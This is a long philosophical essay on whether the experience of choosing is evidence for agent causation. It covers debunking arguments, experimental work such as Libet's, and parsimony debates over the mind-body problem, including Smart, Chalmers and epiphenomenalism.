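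List's alternative possibilities do not give Alice the role that Pereboom describes either. In the model, being undecided leaves open whether she will choose coffee or tea, but whether she is in a state such as p₂ or in p₄ settles it. The difference between these states is a physical detail too fine for psychology to describe. A believer in agent causation wants Alice herself to settle which drink she chooses.

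An agent-causalist also cannot use the reply to the exclusion argument. Alice's intention still counts as a cause because we can test whether it makes a difference, but we have no such test for a further contribution from Alice herself. Dennett's test for real patterns gives a similar result. Gliders in the Game of Life are real, but a glider never turns on a cell that the rule would have left off. Adding that each glider has an irreducible power to move itself would not make the description of the grid any shorter.

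The agent-causalist might reply that social scientists describe people, not their intentions, as making choices. An economist writes, for example, that Alice chose coffee. But economists also write that a company chose to raise its prices, and they explain this by treating the company as an agent that considers its options and picks the most profitable. List thinks that companies may well meet his three conditions too. If explaining behaviour this way were evidence of a causal power that did not reduce to anything going on inside the agent, it would be evidence that companies have that power too, which few believers in agent causation would want to say.

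## Whether the experience of choosing is evidence of agent causation

Alice knows what it is like to choose coffee, whereas an economist cannot ask what it is like to be a company. Alice's experience may give her a reason to believe in agent causation that no study of her behaviour could provide. Stoica accepts that free will differs in this respect from Laplace's God. Newton invoked divine repair to solve a problem about the planets, and nobody claimed to feel it happening, but Alice does seem to feel herself choosing. If what she feels is agent causation, any full account of the world has to include it, and premise 4 is false.

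But it could seem to Alice that she settles what she drinks even if she does not. Both sides have to explain why it seems so, and her experience counts against premise 4 only if the best explanation includes her agent-causing the choice. Von Wachter points out that a successful argument from determinism or causal closure would let us ignore evidence from introspection. The argument from parsimony does not let us ignore it, because its fourth premise is about everything else we know.

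### The case for trusting the experience

In the essay where he defines moral liberty, Reid argues that we have a natural conviction that we act freely. He says that it appears early in life, that everyone has it, and that we rely on it whenever we deliberate, make a promise or blame ourselves. Nobody, he argues, deliberates about doing something he believes is out of his power. Reid concludes that the conviction comes from the way we are made, and that the burden of proof falls on anyone who rejects it. Elsewhere in the same book, however, he says that we are conscious only of what the mind does, not of the power behind it.

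Timothy O'Connor appeals to experience more directly. Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono (2026), in *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, quote his description of deciding to go for a walk on an autumn evening. He is aware of various motives, which rule out some actions and perhaps make others more likely. Within those limits, what he does seems to be up to him. He seems to bring about his decision directly, in a way that nothing earlier had fixed, and the decision does not seem to be the sum of the forces acting on him.

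O'Connor admits that this experience could be an illusion. But in a passage that Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013) quote in *Phenomenal Abilities*, he says we properly assume that things are much as they appear unless we have strong reasons to think otherwise. Someone who doubted the experience without such a reason could doubt much of our other knowledge on the same grounds. Hu (2024) adds in *The Disappearing Agent and the Phenomenology of Agency* that visual illusions are occasional, whereas an illusion of agency would occur every time anyone acted.

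It seems reasonable to start by trusting the experience of choosing. If a person's experience presents her as an agent-cause, a physicalist cannot dismiss it merely because the world would be simpler without agent causation. He has to show either that her experience presents something less than agent causation, or that there is a particular reason to distrust it.

### What the experience presents

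The philosopher Terry Horgan observes that when you move your hand, it feels as though you move it, not as though your wish pushes it or as though you have the wish and then watch the hand go. But he thinks that the experience only leaves out causation by mental states, and does not present the movement as free of such causes. Hu compares this with heat. Hot water does not feel like moving molecules, but it does not feel like something other than moving molecules either, so physicists could discover what heat is without showing that the feeling had misled anyone.

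Clarke, in *Agent Causation and the Phenomenology of Agency*, uses a similar distinction to argue that the experience fits an event-causal theory. Everyone accepts that Alice causes her hand to move. Her experience would conflict with the event-causal theory only if it presented her causing the movement as fundamental, meaning that it does not consist in her desires and intentions causing the movement. Very few people have ever thought of this distinction, and Clarke finds it incredible that other people's experience could include it. Some philosophers might experience their own causing as fundamental, just as a forester might see a pine where other people see only a tree. But they would have got the idea from their theory, and if the theory were false, only those few philosophers would have the illusion.

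Horgan suspects that the apparent conflict comes from the feeling of freedom. We feel that several actions are open to us, whereas he thinks we experience ordinary causes as making their effects inevitable. Clarke doubts that we experience ordinary causes this way. When a basketball player's free throw goes in, she feels that her throw sent the ball through the hoop, but she may not feel that it had to go in.

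Clarke's argument works well if Alice experiences only that she did it. It has less force against O'Connor, who says he seems to himself to be more than the latest link in a chain of causes. If most people had that experience, an event-causal theory would imply that most people are wrong about what they do.

Philosophers who look inwards do not agree that they experience agent causation. Derk Pereboom thinks that a person can experience her perceptions and character as determining her intention and still experience herself as its cause. Tim Bayne suggests that the self we experience may be only the place where the mental events that cause our actions occur. Daniel Dennett reports that we have to wait to see what we will decide, and that the decision then "bubbles up to consciousness from we know not where". Martine Nida-Rümelin once wrote that we experience ourselves as causes of what we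 do, but according to Clarke, she now says only that we experience ourselves as bringing it about.

Honma and colleagues offer an explanation for this disagreement. Anyone can tell coffee from apple juice by taste, but most people cannot describe the flavour in detail. Similarly, Alice may be sure that choosing feels like something, yet be unreliable about whether it feels like undetermined causation by a self. Philosophers' theories may also affect what they experience, or how they describe it.

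### What people report

Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, surveyed 96 students whose introductory philosophy classes had not yet covered free will. The students imagined having made a tough decision and thinking, "I could have chosen otherwise." Then they said what they would mean by this. Sixty-two per cent answered that they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as their desires or the considerations that came to mind. Thirty-five per cent answered that they could have done so even if everything had been exactly the same, and 3 per cent chose neither.

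Deery and colleagues thought this survey had several faults. Its questions were about past decisions, so the students may no longer have had the experience in mind. The decisions were also difficult, and in such cases "I could not have done otherwise" can express commitment, as it did for Luther. And nobody checked that the students understood the answers.

In their own three studies, participants first considered a choice and said whether it felt as if they could take either option. Those who agreed then read an explanation of determinism, called "causal completeness", and answered questions that tested their understanding. People who failed twice did not continue. The rest rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that, if causal completeness were true, the feeling would be mistaken, or that they could not really have chosen differently.

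| Choice | Participants | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a sled left or right, imagined as happening now | 27 | 4.93 |
| Steering a sled left or right, imagined as past | 45 | 5.24 |
| Giving 50 cents to one of two tree charities, imagined | 35 | 5.60 |
| Giving 50 cents to one of two tree charities, real | 37 | 5.78 |
| Giving 50 cents to a tree charity or a children's cancer charity, real | 40 | 5.85 |
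| Pressing one of two buttons for a possible 5-cent bonus, real | 41 | 5.34 |

All these averages are significantly above 4, the midpoint of the scale. To check that people were not just agreeing with whatever they read, Deery and colleagues asked another 38 participants about not knowing which button carried the bonus. These participants tended to disagree that, if causal completeness were true, they had known all along (average 2.66). Deery and colleagues conclude that people experience their choices as undetermined. They add that they are not inclined to treat this as evidence that the choices really are undetermined.

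The wording may have influenced the results. In the explanation of determinism, earlier events made it so that a decision "had to happen", and most of the later questions asked whether people "couldn't really have chosen differently". Someone could agree simply because the two phrases are so similar. The two sled questions instead asked whether there was "something mistaken" about the feeling or the earlier answer. They had the lowest averages, although the sled story also differed in other ways.

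Honma and colleagues raise further doubts. People who have just read about determinism may describe their experience differently from people who have not. Two true-or-false questions are also a weak test of understanding. In a 2023 study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues, participants had passed a basic comprehension test about determinism, but about 95 per cent of one group still agreed with at least one statement implying that determinism would stop people's beliefs and desires from affecting what they do. A similar proportion of another group confused determinism with fatalism, the view that the same things will happen whatever came before. Finally, the question about the bonus button concerned uncertainty about which option pays, whereas philosophers who think that options feel open because we are uncertain mean uncertainty about which option we will choose.

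So it is unclear whether most people experience their choices as undetermined. Even if they do, that is not the same as experiencing agent causation. Event-causal libertarians like Robert Kane also think that some choices are undetermined, and so might someone who thinks choices happen by chance. According to Honma and colleagues, the existing experiments examined only whether people feel able to do otherwise, not how they experience themselves as the source of what they do.

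The closest evidence comes from a study in which Nahmias and colleagues asked 12 people to choose one of three apartments and say aloud whatever came to mind. They said things like "Five miles from campus — that's too far." None mentioned a self that settled an otherwise undetermined choice. But the decision may have been too easy, and people may not mention something that is always present.

In an experiment published in 1927, Honoria Wells and five other trained observers learned the tastes of eight liquids with nonsense names. In each of hundreds of trials, they chose one of two liquids to drink and reported everything they had noticed. Most reports sounded passive. One observer wrote that a liquid called Ziv "seemed to draw me". Later, the observers reported that they were missing something in the choice. After being told to watch closely for it, they began to report an experience of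 the self acting. Wells compared this to learning to see objects through a microscope. Nahmias and colleagues reply that the objects are there whether or not a beginner sees them, whereas training in a theory might create the experience it is supposed to reveal.

### Hidden causes

Horgan warns against confusing not experiencing any cause of an action with experiencing the action as having no cause. The first is common and is weak evidence that the action had no cause. When Alice recognises a friend's face, she doesn't feel the nerve cells that make this possible, but she doesn't conclude that nothing in her brain was responsible. Failing to notice a cause is evidence against it only if she would probably have noticed it had it been there. Similarly, Richard Holton argues that people may notice that their beliefs and desires have not settled what they will choose, and infer that nothing has,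 although something they cannot notice may have done so.

This suggests a debunking explanation, which accounts for a belief without requiring it to be true. *The psychology of volition* quotes one from Spinoza, who held that people think they are free because they are conscious of their actions but not of what causes them. Laplace also called the belief an illusion. Baron d'Holbach considered someone who tries to prove he is free by choosing to move his hand or keep it still. D'Holbach replied that the wish to win the argument is itself a motive that determines what he does (quoted in Speaks, *The determinist challenge to free will*, 2006). Stoica suggests that, if physicalism is true, the sense of free will probably evolved because animals that treat their behaviour as their own take better care of themselves.

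The physicalist can also make the point without knowing exactly how the feeling arises. Let E be Alice's feeling that she settled the choice, together with her saying so afterwards. Let S be the complete physical state of Alice and her surroundings shortly before, and let A be the hypothesis that she agent-causes her choices. If physical causes fix the probability of E, then

Pr(E | S and A) = Pr(E | S and not A)

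Saying "I chose it" is a movement of the body, so premise 3 covers it. Physicalists think that the physical state also fixes what Alice feels. They need not hold that consciousness is an illusion, because the argument assumes that she has the feeling and concerns only its cause. If the equation holds, her brain would produce the same feeling and the same words whether or not she agent-caused anything. Her experience would then be no evidence of agent causation, just as a fuel gauge stuck at full is no evidence that there is petrol in the tank.

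### Experiments on the feeling of will

Psychologists have tried to show more directly that the feeling of will can be wrong. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley argued that we feel we have willed an action when we interpret one of our thoughts as its cause. We do this if the thought comes just before the action, is consistent with it, and has no obvious rival as a cause. Wegner concluded that the feeling shows that we think we caused an action, not what actually caused it.

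Their main experiment, "I Spy", tested the effect of timing. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Mind's Self-Portrait* describes how a participant and a confederate of the experimenters each put their fingers on a small board fixed to a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor over a picture of small objects and stopped every half-minute or so. The participant wore headphones and heard words, some of which named objects in the picture. On some trials, the confederate had secret instructions to force the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The 51 participants then rated how much they had intended each stop on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged about 60 when they heard the word "swan" one or five seconds before a forced stop on the swan, and about 45 when they heard it 30 seconds before or one second after.

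This result shows that hearing a word at the right moment makes people more inclined to say that they intended something another person did. But the ratings were near the middle of the scale, and the participants were moving the board together with someone else, so they had good reason to be unsure who had stopped it. The experiment does not show that people are often wrong in ordinary cases, just as a visual illusion does not show that we usually see things that are not there.

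It also tested people's judgements about their intentions, not about agent causation. An agent-causalist denies that a free choice is just one caused by the person's thoughts, so he could even welcome the discovery that we misjudge what our thoughts cause. But the result does help the physicalist explain why Alice credits herself with her choice. The feeling of authorship may depend partly on not noticing any rival cause, and she notices none of the causes in her neurons.

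In Benjamin Libet's 1983 experiment, as Honma and colleagues describe it, six participants flexed their fingers or wrist 40 times while watching a clock that completed a turn every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards, they reported the clock's position when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a slow build-up of brain activity called the readiness potential, which began 500 to 550 milliseconds before the movement and 350 to 400 milliseconds before the reported awareness.

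Many people took this to mean that the brain decides before the person does. But Chisholm held that someone can cause an event in his brain without knowing it, so an agent-causalist could say that the participants caused the activity that began the readiness potential and became aware of it later. Libet himself distinguished acting now from deliberating about what to do. Nobody has a reason to flex a wrist at one moment rather than another, so the experiment has little to do with choices made for reasons.

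In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that the early part of the readiness potential is not a decision at all. In their model, the activity x that prepares a movement changes according to

dx = (I − kx) dt + c dB

where I is a weak, steady push from the instruction to move at some point, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, and c dB is random noise. The push alone takes x only as far as I/k, which is just below the threshold for moving. The movement happens when noise carries x over the threshold. Researchers line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average them, so they select stretches in which the noise happened to be rising. Meteorologists would get a similar curve if they averaged the temperatures leading up to the hottest day of each summer. It would climb for several days, even if nothing had made the record inevitable when the climb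 began.

The three researchers tested the model by interrupting people with clicks and having them respond as fast as possible. The fastest responses tended to follow a slow build-up like the readiness potential, although nobody could have been preparing for a click that came without warning. In the model, the brain becomes committed to moving only about 150 milliseconds beforehand, which is close to when Libet's participants said they became aware of wanting to move.

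Later work has made Libet's result look weaker still. Tomáš Dominik and colleagues found in 2017 that people who had not practised reporting when they moved gave about the same time for the urge as for the movement. This suggests that people infer the time of the urge rather than observe it. Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, had people choose between charities. The usual readiness potential appeared when both charities would receive the same amount whatever people chose, but it was largely absent when the choice decided which charity might receive $1,000. A 2021 meta-analysis by Moritz Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese found that the timings in later experiments broadly matched Libet's, but that only a few small studies had measured the gap between the brain activity and awareness.

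If Schurger and his colleagues are right, Libet did not record the brain deciding before the person did. That is still not evidence for agent causation, because noise finally triggers the movement in their model. An agent-causalist could claim that the agent controls what looks like noise, but this would be a further hypothesis that no recording supports.

### Yudkowsky's proposal

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that anyone stuck on the question "Do I have free will?" should first ask "Why do I think I have free will?" The second question has an answer whether or not the belief is true, because something must have caused people to hold it. In *Dissolving the Question*, he asks for a description of the mental process that would lead people to argue about free will. He thinks it is not enough to say that the belief helped our ancestors survive, because this doesn't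 explain how the mind produces it. By this standard, Stoica's evolutionary suggestion is incomplete.

Yudkowsky's own answer, in *Possibility and Could-ness*, starts from how a planning program works. The program lists the actions available to it, works out what each would lead to, and marks those outcomes as reachable. Then it compares them and picks an action. If it is choosing between coffee and tea, it has to mark both as reachable before it can compare them, although it will bring about only one. A deterministic program can do this. If Alice's brain does something similar, both drinks will seem possible to her until she decides, and which one she gets will seem to depend on her. Yudkowsky thinks it does depend on her, because the process that compares the drinks is Alice deciding.

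This explains well why options seem open, and it does not make deliberation pointless or the feeling entirely mistaken. It does less to explain O'Connor's impression that nothing earlier fixed his decision. A planner can work without representing what causes its planning, so its decisions might seem to begin with itself. This is a conjecture about human brains, and nobody has confirmed it in detail.

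The proposal is also fair to agent-causalists, who can answer that Alice thinks she agent-causes her choices because she does. That is the right kind of answer for many beliefs. An explanation of why she thinks there is a cup in front of her, for example, should mention the cup.

### Would the same reasoning discredit perception?

A defender of O'Connor will say that the debunking argument proves too much. Suppose light from the cup puts Alice's visual system into state R. Once we know that she is in R, the cup makes no further difference to what she sees:

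Pr(she sees a cup | R and cup) = Pr(she sees a cup | R and no cup)

This equation has the same form as the one about agent causation. If that one showed that her experience of choosing was no evidence of agency, this one would show that her experience of the cup was no evidence of a cup. Reid similarly objected to philosophers who trusted reason but not the senses, since he said both faculties came out of the same shop.

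The reply is right that the equation is not enough by itself. We also have to ask how Alice came to be in the state that produced the experience. She is far more likely to be in R if there is a cup. If the chance of R is 99 per cent with a cup in front of her and 1 per cent without, then

Pr(R | cup) / Pr(R | no cup) = 0.99 / 0.01 = 99

and her experience favours the cup by almost 99 to 1. For agent causation, if premise 3 is true,

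Pr(S | A) / Pr(S | not A) = 1

because earlier physical states fixed the chance of S whether or not Alice agent-causes anything, and still earlier states fixed the chance of those. In the case of the cup, the physical story of how she came to have the experience includes the cup. However far back we trace the story of her feeling that she settled the choice, it never includes an irreducible power to settle it.

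Much of what Alice believes about her own mind passes the same test. She thinks she wanted coffee, and her wanting it helps to explain both why she took it and why she says she wanted it. A physicalist can also accept that she chose. Only the further claim, that her choosing was more than the activity of her parts, does not help to explain why she believes it.

A sceptic could imagine a demon that gives Alice all the experiences she would have if there were a cup. Her experience cannot count against that hypothesis, because it is just as probable if there is a demon as if there is a cup. But the demon hypothesis replaces a simple explanation of why Alice sees the cup, feels its weight and can photograph it with a more complicated one. Someone who denies agent causation keeps the physical explanation of Alice's experience and adds nothing, so an agent-causalist would be wrong to say that this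 is no better than believing in the demon. A person who relies on the razor can therefore believe in cups and leave out agent causation, although the razor needs a defence in both cases.

O'Connor holds that an agent's power arises from the way the brain is organised, so he could also reply that the same organisation might produce both the power and the feeling of having it. The feeling would then be a reliable sign of the power without being its effect, as a falling barometer is a sign of a storm. But we trust barometers because people have independently observed the storms that follow. Nobody has observed agent causation except, supposedly, through the feeling. Brains organised in this way would still produce the feeling even if no law connected them with the power.

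Evolution does not connect the experience of choosing to agent causation either. Natural selection could have given us an accurate sense of our own agent-causal power if that power had affected how our ancestors behaved. But a power that leaves every physical probability unchanged cannot affect anyone's survival.

Hu is still right that if the experience presents agent causation and there is none, we are wrong whenever we act. But we have made errors on this scale before. The Earth seems to be at rest to everyone who stands on it, and we accept that it moves partly because physics explains why we would not feel the motion. A debunking explanation gives us the kind of particular reason for distrust that O'Connor asks for. For example, someone who learns that a red light is shining on a wall can no longer tell from how the wall looks whether it is red, even though it may be.

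All of this assumes premise 3. If agents changed the physical probabilities of what they did, they could also change what they felt and said about it. The experience of choosing might then be evidence of agent causation, as seeing a cup is evidence of a cup. An agent-causalist who wants to rely on experience therefore has good reason to defend agent causation that affects the brain, and to accept the risk that physicists and neuroscientists will look for the effect and not find it.

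## The same argument applied to consciousness

A physicalist can grant that Alice feels as if she settles her choices and still deny that she agent-causes them. This answer assumes that the feeling exists. But if physical causes account for everything Alice does and says, Occam's razor might seem to count against her feelings too, or at least against anything nonphysical about them. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s, and far fewer have been willing to reject consciousness than to reject agent causation.

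### Smart's argument

Suppose Alice's coffee burns her tongue, and suppose neuroscientists have found that people feel this kind of pain exactly when a certain process, B, is going on in their brains. There are two ways to understand the discovery. Either

pain = B

or pain and B are different things, and a law of nature ties them together.

J. J. C. Smart argued for the first option, known as the identity theory, in his 1959 paper "Sensations and Brain Processes". The second option is a form of dualism, the view that mental states or properties are not physical. A dualist has to accept everything the identity theorist accepts about the brain, and then add nonphysical sensations and the laws that connect them to it. Smart called these additions "nomological danglers", a term he borrowed from Herbert Feigl, because they would hang from the rest of science without helping to explain anything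 else in it. The laws would also be peculiar, because they would relate a sensation to an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons, whereas the basic laws we know relate simple things to one another.

Smart considered the identity a discovery, like the discovery that lightning is an electrical discharge. People knew about lightning for thousands of years without knowing about electricity, and Alice can likewise know that she is in pain without knowing anything about her brain.

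A harder objection, which Smart credited to Max Black, is that Alice recognises her pain by how it feels. Even if the pain is a brain process, its feeling that way might be a non-physical property of the process. We would then need laws connecting that property to the brain, and the identity theory would be no simpler than dualism. Smart replied that when people report their sensations, they leave open what the sensations are like in themselves. Someone who reports an orange after-image is saying roughly that something is going on in her like what goes on when she sees an orange in good light. That something could be entirely physical. Many philosophers think this leaves out how the after-image looks. But Smart needed a reply of this kind, because his theory is simpler than dualism only if it avoids non-physical properties as well as non-physical events.

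He did not think an experiment could settle the matter. If a dualist's laws say that pain occurs when and only when B does, then for any evidence E about when people are in pain,

Pr(E | identity) = Pr(E | dualism with these laws)

The two theories are related in the same way as the theory that physical causes gave Alice's choice of coffee a probability of 1/2 and the theory that her power as an agent did. Smart compared dualism to the hypothesis that the world began in 4004 BC with fossils already in the rocks. That hypothesis also fits all the evidence, but scientists reject it because it leaves too many facts unexplained.

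The comparison seems unfair to dualists. On the 4004 BC hypothesis, it is a coincidence that each fossil looks like the remains of an animal that once lived. But dualists have a law that explains why pain accompanies B every time, and they leave only the law unexplained.

### Is the simpler theory more likely to be true?

Richard Brandt and Jaegwon Kim criticised Smart's argument in 1967. Scientists usually appeal to simplicity when choosing between theories that make different predictions, and their success doesn't clearly show what we should believe when two theories make the same predictions. Huemer notes that by 1984 Smart had come to doubt his own appeal to simplicity.

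Huemer thinks his four explanations of why simplicity matters in science support physicalism no better than they support nominalism. The track record of science does not carry over to this dispute, and physicalism and dualism are not steps in an endless series of theories. Both sides agree that brain states and mental states exist but disagree about how the two are related. Huemer counts four main answers: physicalism, dualism, idealism (everything is mental) and neutral monism (the mental and the physical are both forms of something more basic).

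The explanation based on the number of complex theories gives the wrong result here. Three of these four theories posit one basic kind of thing, and only dualism posits two. If we assign each group a probability of 1/2 and divide it equally among the group's members, dualism gets 1/2 and physicalism gets 1/6. Huemer does not conclude that dualism is more probable, because he thinks any way of grouping the theories is too arbitrary to yield probabilities.

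That leaves likelihood, which favours theories that allow fewer possible observations. Dualism and physicalism both allow almost any, because their defenders can adjust them equally easily to fit whatever neuroscientists find. If pain turns out to go with some process other than B, a dualist can change the law linking pain to B, and a physicalist can identify pain with the other process instead.

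In *Philosophers should prefer simpler theories*, Bradley (2017) answers Huemer on each of the last three points. He argues that before we look at any evidence, we should consider more than the theories philosophers now defend. There could have been basic biological or chemical substances, or angels. If there are n possible kinds of substance, there are n theories on which only one kind exists and n(n − 1)/2 on which exactly two do. With four kinds, there are four one-substance theories and six two-substance theories. If each group gets half the probability, divided equally among its theories, each one-substance theory has a probability of 1/8 and each two-substance theory has a probability of 1/12.

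Bradley is right that the two-substance theories soon outnumber the others, but this way of counting also shows why Huemer finds such figures arbitrary. The probability of physicalism divided by that of the familiar dualism of mind and matter is

(1/2n) ÷ [1/n(n − 1)] = (n − 1)/2

If we count two possible kinds of substance, dualism is twice as probable as physicalism. If we count three, they are equally probable, and if we count 101, physicalism is 50 times as probable as dualism. Nobody knows how many kinds to count. Idealism also gets the same advantage over dualism as physicalism does.

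Bradley's argument from likelihood is stronger. Physicalism implies causal closure, the claim that every physical event has physical causes, whereas some dualists, such as Descartes, think minds move bodies. Suppose half of dualism's probability belongs to versions on which minds move bodies. Learning that causal closure is true would then favour physicalism by 2 to 1. Huemer objects that scientists have not yet explained everything that happens in brains. Bradley replies that the physical world at least appears to be closed, and that this appearance would be less likely if dualism were true.

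But closure favours physicalism only over versions of dualism on which minds affect matter. A dualist who thinks that minds have no physical effects predicts closure with a probability of 1, as the physicalist does. Bradley accepts this, and notes that the same evidence can disconfirm some versions of dualism and confirm others. He makes a similar argument from the correlation between pains and brain processes, which the identity theory guarantees and dualism does not. That argument has no force against dualists who posit strict laws linking the two, and they were the dualists Smart was arguing against.

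### Sober's adjustable parameters

Sober thinks the argument from parsimony succeeds, and his reason does not require the simpler theory to be more probable. In *Ockham's Razor and the Mind-Body Problem*, Sober (2018) notes that philosophers often think observation cannot settle the mind-body problem, because the identity theory, dualism and functionalism all fit a perfect correlation between a mental and a physical property. Functionalism holds that pain is whatever state does a certain job, such as responding to injury. Sober uses Akaike's criterion for predictive accuracy, which deducts one point for each adjustable parameter.

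A simplified case shows how this could favour the identity theory. Let a be the probability that someone is in pain when B is present, and b the probability when it is absent. The identity theory implies that a is 1 and b is 0. Dualism as such leaves both open. Suppose that in 200 observations people are in pain exactly when B is present. The best-fitting values for the dualist are also 1 and 0, so both models give the data a probability of 1, and the natural logarithm of 1 is 0. The scores are

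identity: 0 − 0 = 0

dualism: 0 − 2 = −2

The identity theory comes out two points ahead although both theories fit the data perfectly.

Velasco, reviewing *Ockham's Razors*, doubts that Sober is right about dualism, though he does not have space to say why. Belot worries more generally about justifying parsimony by how well methods like Akaike's perform as the amount of data grows. The simplified case has at least two problems. First, a dualist who proposes a strict law from the start has no parameters to adjust, so he also scores 0. Second, Akaike's proof assumes that repeated estimates of a parameter would form a bell-shaped curve. If the true value of *a* is 1, no estimate can be higher and none will be lower, so there is no such curve and no guarantee that two points is the right penalty.

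So Sober's method gives us a reason to prefer the identity theory to a dualism without specific laws connecting minds and brains, but not to a dualism that includes such laws.

David Lewis argued for the identity theory without relying on parsimony. To say that a combination lock is unlocked is to say that it is in whatever state typically makes it open when someone pulls it. Lewis thought that we understand pain similarly, as the state that injuries typically cause and that makes people wince and complain. If a brain process turns out to have these causes and effects, it is pain. The argument depends on causal closure, since it assumes that something physical plays this causal role. A dualist will reject an earlier step by denying that pain is just whatever plays that role.

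### Consciousness as something to explain

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers is the best-known defender of this reply. In the 1990s he distinguished the "easy problems" of consciousness from the "hard problem". The easy problems are to explain how people do things such as tell colours apart, control their movements and report what is going on in their minds. They are still difficult, but we know that finding the right mechanism would solve them. The hard problem is to explain why any of this comes with experience.

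Chalmers accepts Occam's razor and argues that we need to posit more than physics does. Physicists once hoped to explain electricity and magnetism mechanically, and when this failed they accepted electric charge and new laws as basic. Chalmers thinks we should do the same for experience. On this view, consciousness differs from Laplace's God and from divine repair because nobody posited it to explain something else. A theory has to explain Alice's pain, and Chalmers thinks it needs the additional laws to do so.

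His argument that physics is not enough uses the idea of a zombie, an exact physical copy of Alice that behaves just as she does but has no experiences. He claims that we can coherently conceive of a zombie, and that if we can, zombies are possible. He then argues that if they are possible, the physical facts do not fix the facts about consciousness, so physicalism is false.

Physicalists usually reject one of the first two steps. Some say that a zombie seems conceivable only because we do not understand the brain well enough. Others compare zombies to water that is not H₂O, which people could once conceive of although it is impossible. Saul Kripke had already argued that pain differs from water in this respect. Water seems as if it might not have been H₂O because some other liquid could have looked and tasted like it. But nothing could feel exactly like pain without being pain, so we cannot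 explain the apparent possibility of pain without B in the same way.

If Chalmers's argument works, the extra laws are necessary and the razor does not count against them. If it fails, Smart's theory explains as much as dualism while assuming less. Chalmers's argument therefore has to be assessed before simplicity becomes relevant. Smart knew that philosophical arguments came first, and thought parsimony favoured his theory only if there was no good one for dualism.

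His complaint that the laws are odd is a separate matter. Chalmers has suggested that the basic laws might turn out to be simple, perhaps connecting experience with information wherever it occurs, but nobody has yet found such a law.

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, is one attempt to relate experience to the physical world precisely. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) start from the existence of experience. They say that we do not infer it from other evidence, and that nobody can refute it, because doubting is itself an experience. In their view, we infer the physical world because it is a good explanation of the regularities in our experience. They then identify an experience with a certain structure of causes and effects in a set of neurons, a structure that cannot be broken down into separate parts without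 losing something.

They use this to defend free will. They argue that only what exists can cause anything, and that a conscious whole exists in its own right in a way that the atoms and neurons composing it do not. So Alice, not her neurons, causes her decision. Philosophers normally use the exclusion argument to reach the opposite conclusion, that the neurons cause the decision and the person does not. But although Alice cannot doubt that she has experiences, she can easily doubt that they are structures of the sort the theory describes, and the conclusion that she causes her decision is only as secure as that theory.

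The theory has also had mixed results in experiments. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a study in *Nature* that tested 256 people to compare it with the global workspace theory, according to which we are conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely. The results went against some predictions of each theory. Even clear support for one of them would not have answered Smart's question, because a physicalist could have read that theory as an account of what consciousness is, and a dualist could have read it as a law about what produces consciousness.

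### Epiphenomenalism

A dualist who accepts causal closure has trouble explaining how experience could have any effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999), epiphenomenalists hold that events in the brain cause mental events, but mental events have no physical effects. T. H. Huxley, who defended the view in 1874, compared mental events to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the engine's work. On this view, when Alice burns her tongue, process B both causes her pain and makes her put the cup down, and the pain has no effect on what she does.

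One argument for this view appeals to parsimony. If B is sufficient to make Alice's hand move, we can explain the movement without supposing that the pain also causes it. So we should treat the pain as accompanying B without causing the movement. This resembles the argument against agent causation, except that it denies only that the pain is a cause, not that it exists. It also assumes that the pain and B are different. If the pain is B, then the pain causes the movement, and we don't need to posit anything besides B. An identity theorist can therefore claim to be more parsimonious than an epiphenomenalist.

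Sober rejects the argument even for people who deny that pain is identical to B. He relies on an account of causation on which causes are things we could change to change their effects. To find out whether pain makes Alice put the cup down, we would change the pain, keep the other causes the same, and see whether her hand still moved. The argument for epiphenomenalism assumes that her hand would move just the same if we removed the pain and kept B. But if pain supervenes on B, so that nobody could have B without the pain, this experiment is impossible. Similarly, nobody can change the temperature of a gas while leaving the motion of every molecule as it was, but we do not conclude from this that heating a balloon never makes it burst. We can still do other experiments, such as numbing Alice's tongue, which changes the pain and its physical basis together.

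Michael Baumgartner objects that Sober's own account of causation leads to the opposite conclusion. In James Woodward's version of that account, pain causes the movement only if someone could change the movement by changing the pain while holding fixed every other cause that is not on the path from the pain to the movement. B is such a cause, and nobody can change the pain while holding B fixed, so pain is not a cause. In *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, a reply to a paper by Lawrence Shapiro and Sober, Baumgartner concludes that this account is incompatible with non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend on physical states without being identical to them. He also thinks Sober judges the argument by the wrong standard. If a cause is by definition something that makes a difference nothing else already makes, then parsimony is part of what "cause" means, and we do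 not need data to apply it.

Baumgartner seems right about the definition as Woodward first stated it. But the same reasoning would show that temperature never causes anything, which is a good reason to change the definition. Woodward later revised it so that we no longer have to hold fixed the things on which a supposed cause necessarily depends. Under the revised definition, Alice's pain can be a cause.

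This rescue is available only to physicalists. Chalmers thinks that B could have occurred without pain, since that is what happens in a zombie. It then makes sense to ask what Alice would have done if she had had B and no pain, and if closure is true, she would have put the cup down anyway. She would also have said "Ow, that hurt". A dualist who accepts closure therefore faces the argument that counted against the experience of agency:

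Pr(Alice says it hurts | B and pain) = Pr(Alice says it hurts | B and no pain)

Alice's words are not evidence of non-physical pain, because B would have produced them without it. Chalmers accepts that this looks like a paradox. He answers that Alice's reason to believe she is in pain is the pain itself. On his view, she is directly acquainted with the pain and does not infer it from its effects on what she says or thinks. If he is right, her belief can be justified even though the pain did not cause it.

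### Illusionism

Illusionists think this answer requires us to accept too much. They argue that once we can explain why people say and believe that they have experiences with special inner qualities, we will have no need of the qualities, as Laplace supposedly concluded about God. The British philosopher Keith Frankish gave the view its current name in 2016. He accepts that people see colours and get hurt, but denies that seeing and hurting have the private, indescribable qualities that make consciousness look like a hard problem. He thinks the brain misrepresents its own activity as having them.

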